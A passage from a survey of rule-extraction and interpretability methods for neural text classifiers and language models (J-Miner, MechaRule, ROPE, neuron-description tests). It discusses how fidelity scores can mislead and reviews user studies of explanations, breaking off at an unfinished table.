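One copy of "twitter" removes most of the activation, mainly by taking weight from "://". Four copies switch the feature off completely, and with a second "://" in the text it would take eight. This is therefore also a counting rule, and a finite automaton has no natural way to compare the counts of "twitter" and "://" when they have no upper limit.

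### How well attention rules work

The model's 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues can't examine them all. For each feature they want to explain, they take the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They rank these pairs by the product of the two scores, or by how much the explained feature's activation would change if a pair's contribution changed. The final description joins the highest-ranked pairs with OR.

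The team tested these descriptions on 100 features from each head. Most features could be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules each, although some needed only one. Results were worse in later layers, where features also needed more rules. In the first layer, each input is a single token, so one can write a rule directly in words. Inputs to later layers mix information from many tokens, and the autoencoder's features there may not be the right units for a short rule.

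The test is fairly easy because its positive examples are the texts on which a feature is most active, and its negative examples are random texts on which the feature is inactive. Few random texts contain both "://" and "com", so a description that leaves out the "twitter" exception scores almost as well as one that includes it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test rarely includes texts that resemble the positive examples but do not activate the feature.

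Methods such as SASC, which describe a feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly, have the same weakness, because an absence rule's distractor is missing from those inputs. A reader of the top examples would see many web addresses and conclude that the feature detects them, with no reason to think of Twitter.

Such exceptions are common. The paper reports distractors for over a fourth of features in the first layer and for a majority of features overall. These are rough estimates because the team looked only at the strongest pair for each feature. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, and the feature is less active on them. When the team added one to four copies of a distractor word to the start of matching texts, the activation fell with each copy. There is less evidence for counting rules. The paper gives only a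 few examples, such as a feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

### How J-Miner builds a rule for the label

A classifier's label depends on many attention heads and layers, so even a perfect account of one head would not explain it. J-Miner, a method from Gao and colleagues, skips most of the intermediate steps and fits one small rule to named signals from about half of the model's layers.

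The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned a separate copy for each of six two-label tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality, sentiment in IMDB film reviews, toxicity in comments, and sarcasm in headlines. They built the rules on 1,194 to 2,400 texts per task and tested them on 300 or 600 other texts.

J-Miner first turns activations into words. A language model's last layer converts its vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors in earlier layers are not in the right form for this conversion, so J-Miner adjusts them with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens has a matrix J that records how a small change in that layer's vector changes the last layer's vectors, averaged over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For a vector h, the scores are

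r = U · Norm(J · h)

where Norm rescales the numbers and U is the model's own conversion from vectors to vocabulary scores. J-Miner applies this at every token of the text, in layers 14 to 22 of a model whose last layer is number 23, and also reads the last layer directly. At each point it keeps the three words with the highest scores. It removes words that name the labels or the task, such as "spam" and "toxic", because a rule built on them would explain little.

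Each remaining word becomes a predicate. "Amazing" is true of a text if it is among the top three words anywhere in the layers and positions that J-Miner reads. J-Miner drops predicates that are true of fewer than 3% of the texts and ranks the rest by

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

where π₁(v) and π₀(v) are the shares of texts with each label for which predicate v is true. The labels are the classifier's own. If "click" were true of 80% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and 10% of the others, Δ would be 0.7. A rule with "click" as its only condition would then agree with the classifier on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 85%. In general, the best average for one predicate is ½ + ½Δ.

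J-Miner keeps the 16 predicates with the largest Δ and combines them into either a Boolean rule or a scorecard. For the Boolean rule, it searches for the best combination of at most five conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT. The scorecard adds a fitted weight for each true predicate to a constant and chooses the label by whether the total is above zero.

*NEUROLOGIC*, an earlier method from 2025, reverses these steps. According to Gao and colleagues, it first builds logical rules from neurons that are above or below a threshold, then uses keyword templates to relate the rules to the text. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) is designed to combine the speed of methods that imitate a network's outputs with the closer match to the network's internals that decompositional methods offer.

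### How much of the classifier the rules recover

J-Miner's scorecard matched 76.7% of the classifiers' labels on average with one predicate and 88.8% with 16. The table compares the 16-predicate scorecard with a Boolean rule, a scorecard that uses 16 words from the text, and a baseline that always gives the more common label.

| Task | Most common label | 16 words from the text | Boolean rule | 16 internal predicates |
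|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Tweet sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

Spam is an easy case because one internal predicate matches 95.0% of the labels, and ordinary words also do well. The internal predicates help most on toxicity, where 16 words do barely better than always predicting the most common label. Sarcasm is the hardest task. Using 64 predicates raises fidelity there to 82.8%, but a scorecard that long is no longer easy to take in.

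Choosing each predicate separately could have produced 16 versions of the same signal. To check this, the team tried every pair of predicates. The best pairs matched 82.1% of the labels on average on the test texts, only one percentage point more than the two predicates J-Miner ranked highest. Ranking also matters. With 16 predicates in random order, the share of labels matched was typically about 20 percentage points lower.

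Internal predicates have a less consistent advantage over words when there are more than two labels. On a task that separates hate speech, offensive language and normal posts, the scorecard reached 66.0% with internal predicates and 65.3% with words. On a task that sorts voice commands into seven types, it reached 86.3% with internal predicates and 81.7% with words.

Gao and colleagues repeated four of the two-label tasks with larger Qwen models and with models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Internal predicates beat words in all 24 combinations of task and model, by 11.5 to 35.5 points. The team also replaced the Jacobian lens with two other ways of reading activations. Average fidelity on the same four tasks was 89.9% with the lens, 90.8% with the model's own conversion without the adjustment, and 91.7% with features from a sparse autoencoder. The lens had the lowest fidelity, but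 its predicates were the easiest to read, since 63 of the 64 selected had complete English words as names, compared with 24 of 64 without the adjustment. Autoencoder features have no names.

### What "amazing" means in a rule

The predicates' names are easy to misread because, when a predicate was true, its word occurred in the text only 9.8% of the time on average. The share ranged from 1.5% for toxicity to 27.0% for formality. When the team refitted the scorecards using only the cases where the word was missing, average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.6%. With only the cases where the word was present, fidelity fell to 63.3%, below the 71.7% for ordinary words.

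For example, the predicates "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all true of the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", although only "bad" is in the text. J-Miner gets "amazing" from the activations at "soooo", perhaps because people often write "soooo" before strong praise. In the scorecard, "amazing" counts towards a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" count more heavily against it. The total is −2.3, which gives a negative label, the same as the classifier's. The Boolean rule also gives a negative label, because it requires both "bad" and "worse" to be false for a positive one.

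In this explanation, the predicate "amazing" means that the word appears at least once among the top three words the lens produces from the model's activations. The tweet itself need not contain praise. Similarly, "NOT worse" means that "worse" is never among the top three words, not that the text describes something as better.

Gao and colleagues count a predicate as literal only if its exact name occurs in the text, so a non-literal predicate can still be closely related to a word in the text. For example, "happy" in response to "happiness" would count as non-literal, as would "bad" in response to "terrible". Such close matches are still useful because they let one predicate cover many wordings.

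It is less clear whether the predicates lead to the label or are early signs of it. The prompt gives the task before the text, so the model can start classifying a tweet while processing it. "Bad" might then be active because the model has already classified the tweet as negative.

Some results are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Rules using only layer 14 activations matched 83.0% to 89.0% of the labels for tweets, film reviews and toxicity. Reading the label directly at the same layer, from the position where the model gives its answer, matched only 54.7% to 60.3%. The signals are therefore present in the text's tokens before the answer can be read at the end of the prompt.

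But a judgement could also form at the text's tokens first. When the team ignored activations at tokens without letters or digits, mostly punctuation, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 84.7% for toxicity and from 84.3% to 80.5% for tweets. A full stop has little meaning of its own, so at least some of the useful signals at punctuation must summarise the preceding text.

### Deleting the words behind a predicate

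To test whether the classifier uses what the predicates detect, Gao and colleagues deleted from each text the words where J-Miner had found the true predicate with the largest weight. If that predicate had counted towards "toxic", the deletion should move the classifier's score towards "not toxic". For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words from the same text.

In one comment, J-Miner detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both words moved the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and changed the label to "not toxic". Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the label unchanged.

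Across the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often than with random deletion. The gain ranged from 6.7 points for sarcasm to 21.5 for toxicity. Even so, the score moved as predicted in only 51% to 74% of the edited texts, depending on the task. The test left out more than a third of the texts, for example because no predicate was true of them or deletion would have removed at least half their words.

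Random deletion is a weak comparison because it often removes words like "the". Deleting the words that LIME or a similar method ranks highest would be a stronger one, and would show whether J-Miner's predicates locate important words better than existing tools do. Editing the text also can't isolate a single predicate. Deleting "dark" and "shameless" turned off "hate" and three other predicates at once, so the result shows that the words matter to the classifier, but not that the "hate" signal does. Testing the signal itself requires changing it inside the model while keeping the text the same.

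### Switching off neurons

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) make this kind of internal change in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. Their method, MechaRule, searches for individual neurons that a model needs for a task and attaches a rule to each neuron describing when the model needs it. A neuron here is one number in the output of a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They switch a neuron off by replacing that number with its average over 256 prompts.

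The main test of MechaRule is arithmetic with whole numbers below 300, not text classification. MechaRule begins with rules about which problems the model gets right. A language model proposes predicates such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200", and a rule learner combines them into rules. These rules divide the problems into groups, and different neurons may matter for different groups.

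Testing every neuron separately would be slow, since even the smallest model has about 43,000 candidates. MechaRule switches off a large group of neurons in one layer and checks how many answers change. If the results give fair confidence that fewer than 20% change, it discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and repeats the test until it reaches single neurons. With one important neuron among 1,024, this takes about 21 tests instead of 1,024.

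The shortcut works only if a group's effect is large whenever one of its members has a large effect. Sovrano and colleagues compared it with testing every candidate for one rule per model. The shortcut found 456 of the 596 neurons that turned correct answers into wrong ones, including all 89 that changed at least half the answers in a group of problems. It needed 2% to 4% as many tests, but it found only 24 of the 207 neurons that turned wrong answers into correct ones, so it is much less useful for explaining a model's errors.

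For each neuron it finds, MechaRule learns a rule that predicts which answers will change when the neuron is off. The team calls a rule high-quality if its predictions correlate with the actual changes at 0.70 or higher, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Correct answers | Neurons found | High-quality rules, held-out problems | High-quality rules, all eligible problems | Wrong answers that some neuron corrects |
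|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 | 11.7% |

For Qwen2-7B, many more rules pass on held-out problems than on all problems, although rules usually do worse on data they were not fitted to. A small held-out sample might explain this, so 114 may overstate how many neurons have a reliable rule. The last column counts a wrong answer if switching off at least one of the neurons would correct it, but using this would require knowing which neuron to switch off for each problem.

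In all three models, every correct answer became wrong when the team switched off one or another of the neurons. A single neuron that disrupts everything would be enough to produce this result, so it isn't strong evidence that the team found the neurons responsible for arithmetic. When the team switched off one early-layer neuron in Qwen2-7B, at most 3% of the sampled answers remained correct. Such a neuron may be necessary for producing any sensible output, and a rule about when it matters would then explain little about arithmetic. The neurons that affect only certain problems are more informative. For GPT-J, the result also covers only the 2% of problems it answered correctly.

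Different internal methods can identify different parts of the same model as important. A faster technique that estimates each neuron's importance from gradients placed 37 of its top 50 neurons in Qwen2-7B's layer 27 and none in layers 3 and 4. When researchers switched neurons off, 42 of the 50 with the strongest effects were in layers 3 and 4. The replacement value also affected the results. Researchers found 135 neurons with rules when they replaced each activation with an average for each position, but only 50 when they used the observed value closest to the activation's average.

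A smaller experiment, on HANS, is closer to text classification. HANS is a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model wrongly infers one sentence from another because they share words, as in "The lawyer saw the doctor" and "The doctor saw the lawyer". On 1,024 examples, MechaRule found high-quality rules on held-out data for 23 neurons in Qwen2-7B and 24 in Qwen2-1.5B. It found them only when the team switched neurons off both while the model processed the sentences and while it answered. In the arithmetic experiments, switching them off during the answer had been enough.

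However, the models were poor at the task. Qwen2-7B was right 61.5% of the time, Qwen2-1.5B 32.3% and GPT-J never, while guessing between the two equally common labels would be right half the time. GPT-J probably never gave a usable label. Qwen2-1.5B also scored below chance, so some of its rules may describe when it answers in the expected format rather than how it compares two sentences.

Switching a neuron off can show that the model needs it for a particular answer, but not that the neuron is sufficient to produce the answer or that the attached rule describes what it computes. For example, a neuron might be active on every problem but matter only when the model is close to a mistake. The rule would then describe the difficult problems rather than what the neuron computes. J-Miner's predicates have not yet been tested this way. One could remove the "hate" signal from the activations,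 leave "dark" and "shameless" in the comment, and check whether the classifier still labels the comment toxic.

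## How well rules match the model, and how the match can mislead

J-Miner's scorecards, with 16 predicates read from the classifier's activations, matched the classifier's label on 88.8% of texts on average. This is far above the majority baseline, but a rule set can match a classifier this often without describing how it decides.

### Agreement because both are right

Two accurate classifiers agree on most texts even if they rely on entirely different features. With two labels, they disagree only when exactly one is wrong. If a classifier labels 95% of texts correctly and a rule set labels 90% correctly, they disagree on at most 15% (5% + 10%), so fidelity is at least 85% whichever features the classifier uses.

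The texts that the classifier gets wrong are more informative, because a rule set can match the classifier's labels on them only by making the same mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 texts correctly, and we compare two rule sets.

| | Agrees when the classifier is right | Agrees when the classifier is wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set A | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% |
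| Rule set B | 900 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 95% |

Rule set A always gives the correct label, so it would match any classifier with 95% accuracy equally well. Rule set B reproduces every one of this classifier's mistakes. Their fidelity is the same because

fidelity = a × c + (1 − a) × e

where a is the classifier's accuracy, c is the share of its correct labels that the rules reproduce, and e is the share of its errors that they reproduce. At 95% accuracy, going from none of the errors to all of them adds only five points.

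Gao and colleagues measured e for J-Miner. Their six two-label classifiers made 281 errors on 3,300 test texts. J-Miner's scorecards gave the same wrong label in 186 cases, or 66.2%, and scorecards built from 16 ordinary words did so in 143, or 50.9%. The 43 extra cases add only 1.3 percentage points to overall fidelity. A rule set that always gave the correct label would have reproduced none of the errors but still matched the classifiers on 3,019 texts, or 91.5%. That is higher than the fidelity of J-Miner's scorecards, which was 88.0% with all texts counted equally.

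A poor rule set can also reproduce many errors by being wrong often, and even a coin flip would reproduce half of them. The word scorecards matched only 71.6% of the labels that the classifiers got right, compared with 90.0% for J-Miner's scorecards. If the mistakes of J-Miner's scorecards were unrelated to the classifiers', they would have reproduced only about a tenth of the errors. J-Miner's scorecards and the classifiers clearly tend to fail on the same texts, though this may be partly because some texts are hard for any method or have doubtful labels. Toxicity accounts for 87 of the 281 errors, and its labels come from cutting a toxicity score at 0.5, so a borderline comment can count as an error either way.

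In a second control, Gao and colleagues kept the 16 predicates but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's labels. Average fidelity was 88.7%, down from 88.8%, and the refitted scorecards reproduced 179 (63.7%) of the classifier's errors. Fitting to the classifier's labels therefore made almost no difference to the weights. The scorecards must get most of their information about a particular classifier from the predicates, which J-Miner extracts from that classifier's activations and selects using that classifier's labels.

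This control does not test whether another model's activations would have worked as well. One could train a second classifier on the same task, build a scorecard from its activations, and count how many of the first classifier's errors that scorecard reproduces. If it reproduced about as many as the original scorecard, the rules would describe the task more than they describe the model.

A surrogate can also match a model closely without capturing what makes the model accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to them accounted for 78%. The network's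 advantage over a simple formula was in the 8% of variation in its predictions that the surrogate missed. Reporting the accuracy of both the rules and equally simple rules fitted to the correct labels would reveal this problem.

### A second model that supplies the answer

J-Miner's scorecards normally need the classifier's activations to determine which predicates are true. Gao and colleagues also trained a text reader, a separate language model with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 predicates from the text alone. They kept the scorecard's weights fixed and compared two versions of the reader, one trained only to reproduce the predicates and one also trained to match the classifier's label probabilities.

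| What supplies the predicates | Fidelity | Macro F1 for the predicates |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's activations | 88.8% | not applicable |
| Reader trained on the predicates | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader trained on the predicates and the label | 93.3% | 0.655 |
| None: the same small model predicts the label directly | 92.8% | not applicable |

The scorecard matched the classifier better with the second reader's imperfect predicates than with the real ones. This reader got all 16 predicates right on 17.1% of texts and misjudged an average of 4.2 per text. But when its mistakes changed the scorecard's total, they moved it towards the classifier's label 91.0% of the time.

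This changed the explanation for the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The first reader missed "amazing" and added seven predicates that count towards a negative label, which lowered the scorecard's total from −2.3 to −8.8. The label stayed the same, but the explanation made the evidence look one-sided when the classifier's activations contained conflicting signals.

The effect was largest for sarcasm, where the second reader raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3% although its F1 score for the predicates was only 0.363. A reader that can predict the classifier's label can encode it in the 16 yes-or-no answers, similar to the leakage in concept-based classifiers. Training on the predicates alone doesn't fully prevent this, because a predicate's value carries information about the label and Gao and colleagues chose which saved version of each reader to use by its agreement with the classifier.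 GloVE's rules raise a similar concern because they need a language model to judge whether each condition holds.

The remedy is to report how accurately the helper reproduces the predicates and how well it performs without the rules. The small model that predicted the label directly did about as well as the helper with the scorecard, with no statistically significant difference on any task. The 93.3% is therefore evidence that the scorecard can run without the original classifier. The 88.8% is the better measure of the explanation because its predicates come from that classifier, and Gao and colleagues also treat it that way.

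### Rules that stop matching on new data

Fidelity may drop when rules are applied to a different collection of texts. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, tested for a similar drop using tables of bail decisions, school records and patient records. They fitted rules to a neural network's labels for one state, school district or county and measured fidelity on another. MUSE, the method that builds rules from frequent combinations, lost 21% to 23% of its fidelity.

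Their own method, ROPE, tries to prevent such losses while it fits the rules. It makes copies of each case with a few values slightly changed and has the classifier label them. A rule counts as wrong about a case if the classifier gives at least one copy a different label from the rule's. ROPE can fit a single rule set to all the data or divide the data into groups and fit one set to each.

| Data | MUSE | ROPE, one rule set | ROPE, several rule sets |
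|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| School records | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Patient records | 0.79 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE's single rule set lost little fidelity on the bail data. The small loss is less impressive because its fidelity started much lower and ended only 0.02 above MUSE's. The version with several rule sets had higher fidelity both before and after the change. In another test on the bail data, the model to be explained was a rule set, so Lakkaraju and colleagues could compare the rules directly. ROPE's single rule set shared 6.2 rules with the model and MUSE's shared 4.4, even though both methods fitted their rules to data from the other state. All of these data sets were tables, and the altered copies that ROPE needs are harder to produce for text.

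Simplified versions of a model's internals can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket. They simplified the vectors that determine one layer's attention weights, either by reducing them to a few dimensions or by replacing each with the centre of a cluster. Researchers have long used this kind of clustering to extract rules from recurrent networks.

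The simplified model, reduced to four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with bracket patterns seen in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

A different simplification erred in the other direction. It made the layer use only the best-matching bracket, which is close to how a person might write the rule. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but not on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right only about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. A tidy rule can therefore hide a model's weakness. Because this simplification did not depend on any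 data, fitting on a wider range of examples would not have fixed the mismatch.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head, the simplified model's predictions of words repeated from earlier in the code matched the original model's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time.

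Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in larger language models in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They studied sparse autoencoders and similar tools, and argue that, on unfamiliar text, a model uses different directions in its activations from those the tool learned. Their remedy rotates the tool's features towards the new directions and then refits them, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations.

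The measure was how much the model's output score fell after removing the 32 features that the tool ranked most important. For GPT-2 on prompts designed to produce false statements, it rose from 0.74 to 0.96 after the full adjustment. Rotation alone aligned the directions perfectly but lowered the measure to 0.44. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. Rules built on autoencoder features, including one version of J-Miner, may need a similar adjustment before anyone applies them to a new kind of text.

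Stable fidelity on new data doesn't guarantee a reliable model either. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. A linear surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions in those areas and in the richest tenth, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. Although fidelity was unchanged in the richest tenth, the network's typical error was nearly 80% larger there than in the middle group, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. An evaluation on new data should therefore report the accuracy of both the classifier and the rules as well as fidelity.

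### Different rules with the same score

Even perfect fidelity may not be enough to choose between explanations. Suppose we test a toxicity classifier on 600 comments, of which 200 contain an insult and mention a nationality, and 400 do neither. The classifier labels the 200 toxic and the 400 not toxic. We want to know whether it uses rule A, "if the comment contains an insult, then toxic", or rule B, "if the comment mentions a nationality, then toxic".

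| Comment | Number in the test set | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Another Belgian driver, what an idiot" | 200 of this kind | toxic | toxic |
| "Great match last night" | 400 of this kind | not toxic | not toxic |
| "What an idiot" | 0 | toxic | not toxic |
| "My Belgian neighbour bakes bread" | 0 | not toxic | toxic |

Rules A and B both have 100% fidelity, but rule A describes a classifier that works as intended and rule B describes one that discriminates. Joining their conditions with AND or OR also gives 100% fidelity. The classifier's labels for the last two comments would show which of the four rules fits.

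In real data, such comments may be rare rather than absent. If they make up one in 1,000 comments, a random test set of 600 has a 55% chance of containing none. If the set contains one, the wrong rule's fidelity falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. An analyst who wants to tell the rules apart has to look for such comments or write them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately produced misleading rule sets for a classifier of bail cases. The classifier used race and gender, but not whether defendants had previously been in jail or had failed to appear in court. The researchers built three explanations and measured their fidelity on held-out cases.

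| Explanation | Race and gender | Previous jail and failure to appear | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | left out | left out | 97.3% |
| Second | included | included | 98.9% |
| Third | left out | included | 98.2% |

The third explanation leaves out what the classifier uses and includes what it doesn't use, yet it has higher fidelity than the first. In a study with 41 law students, 9.1% of those who saw the classifier's actual rules said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the third explanation. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is very large.

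This kind of substitution works when the permitted features can stand in for the forbidden ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that there is a rule set without the forbidden features whose disagreement with the classifier is at most

d + 2r + s

Here d is the disagreement of the best unrestricted rule set, r is the disagreement between the original classifier and the best classifier that avoids the forbidden features, and s is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the second classifier's explanation. If d is 2%, r is 1% and s is 0, a rule set that hides the forbidden features can have a fidelity of at least 96%. Text offers many possible substitutes for forbidden features, because names, places and dialect can indicate a writer's background.

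Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people ask for several explanations, such as one that shows the classifier's behaviour separately for each race. They let six more participants do this, and only one trusted the classifier. This approach depends on people knowing which feature to ask about.

Many different rule sets can also fit the same classifier well, even when nobody is trying to mislead. Gao and colleagues drew internal predicates at random from the hundreds or thousands available for each task and fitted scorecards to them. For spam, scorecards using 64 random predicates typically matched 96.3% of the classifier's labels, compared with 98.7% for the 64 highest-ranked predicates. Many different lists therefore describe the spam classifier's labels almost equally well, and a predicate's presence in one list is weak evidence that the classifier depends on it. For toxicity, random predicates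 reached only 78.0%, compared with 90.8% for the highest-ranked ones. Refitting the rules on resampled texts, as Ramon and colleagues did, helps show which predicates recur.

### Whether the model uses what the rule describes

A predicate can also track a signal that is present inside the model but has no effect on its output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested for both presence and effect in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They examined neuron descriptions, such as "days of the week", from earlier work by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 also used each description to predict the neuron's activations on a few excerpts, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored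 at least 0.8.

Their observational test treats a description as a rule, for example that the neuron is active if and only if the text mentions a day of the week. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the description and measured how often the neuron failed to respond. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the description.

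The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. The average F1 score was 0.56. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about their neurons. But within this sample, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1 scores.

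The GPT-4 score can miss such errors because it uses only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The mistake affects the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Testing "2000" and "2001" equally often would show a precision of 50%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which sets out a common framework for such tests, lists earlier studies that measured only precision or only recall, so a description that was too narrow or too broad could still score well.

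For the intervention test, the team changed activations inside the model. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The team could then run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the values of the neurons whose descriptions mention years, and copy those values into the first run. If these neurons carry the year that the model uses, the answer should change to "2001". The actual tests covered numbers, verbs, times and places, with tasks such as converting units and naming capitals.

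Changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions altered the answers about as often as changing randomly chosen neurons. Only the neurons chosen for numbers did better than random, and they still did far worse than neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, changing the top 20% of neurons by that measure had 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. Some neurons therefore did affect the answers, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

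One reply is that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Huang and colleagues partly agree, since they found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer, and they think concepts are probably spread over many neurons. A neuron that had no effect in their interventions could still matter for some other task. The descriptions date from 2023, and a newer model might write better ones, but those would still need to be tested on cases like "2001".

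Vague wording makes both tests harder. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest writing the descriptions in a programming language instead. This would remove the ambiguity, but code, like RuleChef's patterns, could not easily express every concept.

### What a sound evaluation reports

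A single fidelity score leaves these problems hidden. A more useful evaluation reports at least the following:

- The majority baseline, and how much of the remaining gap the rules close: (fidelity − baseline) / (1 − baseline). For J-Miner's 16-predicate scorecards, this gives 97% for spam, 78% for toxicity and 45% for sarcasm.
- The number of classifier errors and the share that the rules reproduce, next to the share of correct labels that they reproduce. The number matters because the spam classifier made only six errors, of which the scorecard reproduced three. Even with all 281 errors, the margin of uncertainty is about five or six points either way, so the difference between 66.2% and 63.7% could be chance.
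- Fidelity and accuracy on texts from another source or period, without refitting the rules. Gao and colleagues describe their own rules as approximations for one trained classifier and one distribution of texts.
- The results of interventions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test that edits an input so that it no longer meets a rule's conditions and counts how often the classifier's label changes. If another rule still applies after the edit, the label may rightly stay the same, so one should compare the classifier with the whole rule set on the edited text. For predicates read from activations, the intervention has to change the activations too.
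- The number of rules and conditions, with fidelity at several sizes. J-Miner needed one predicate to match 90% of the spam classifier's labels on the texts used to build the rules, two for toxicity and three for formality. On new texts, the two toxicity predicates matched 86.0%.

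## What people can do with the rules

A rule set can do well on fidelity and intervention tests and still be of no use to its readers, because neither test requires showing anyone the rules. Readers may want to predict the label a new text will get, decide whether to trust the classifier, find its faults or correct the rules. Researchers have examined all four uses, mostly in small studies and often with tabular data instead of text.

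### Predicting the classifier's labels

If an explanation helps people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict its labels for new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability. The 2018 Anchors paper tested it with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the four tasks used tables, one about income and one about whether released prisoners would be rearrested. In the other two, a system answered questions about a picture.

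For the tabular datasets, each student looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the classifier's labels for ten new cases. They predicted labels again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. Students could answer "I don't know", and the team calculated precision only from the cases they answered. The table shows precision after one explanation, with the share of cases answered in brackets.

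| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100% (43.1%) |
| Rearrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| First picture | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Second picture | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

With an anchor, students were nearly always right when they answered. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income case, compared with 28.5 for LIME. A rule makes clear which cases it covers, so students knew when to say "I don't know".

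However, students often declined to predict. Multiplying the share of cases they predicted by the share of those predictions that were correct gives the approximate share of all cases they predicted correctly. For income, this was 44% without an explanation, 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor. For rearrest, one anchor lowered it from 53% to 24%, and a second raised it to only 43%. Anchors helped students avoid wrong predictions more than they helped them make correct ones.

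Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required people to answer every case, so that narrow explanations would have no advantage. They also chose the inputs so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly. Otherwise, people could have done well by working out the correct label and assuming the classifier would agree.

Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted income from a table. Besides LIME and Anchors, the pair tested a method that shows a similar known example, another that shows which edits would reverse the label, and a combination of all four.

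In the forward test, which made up half of the study, participants saw 16 examples with the classifier's labels and predicted its labels for new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. In the other half, a counterfactual test, they saw an input with its label and predicted the label of an altered copy, first without an explanation of the original label and then with one. The table combines both tests and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

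| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table |
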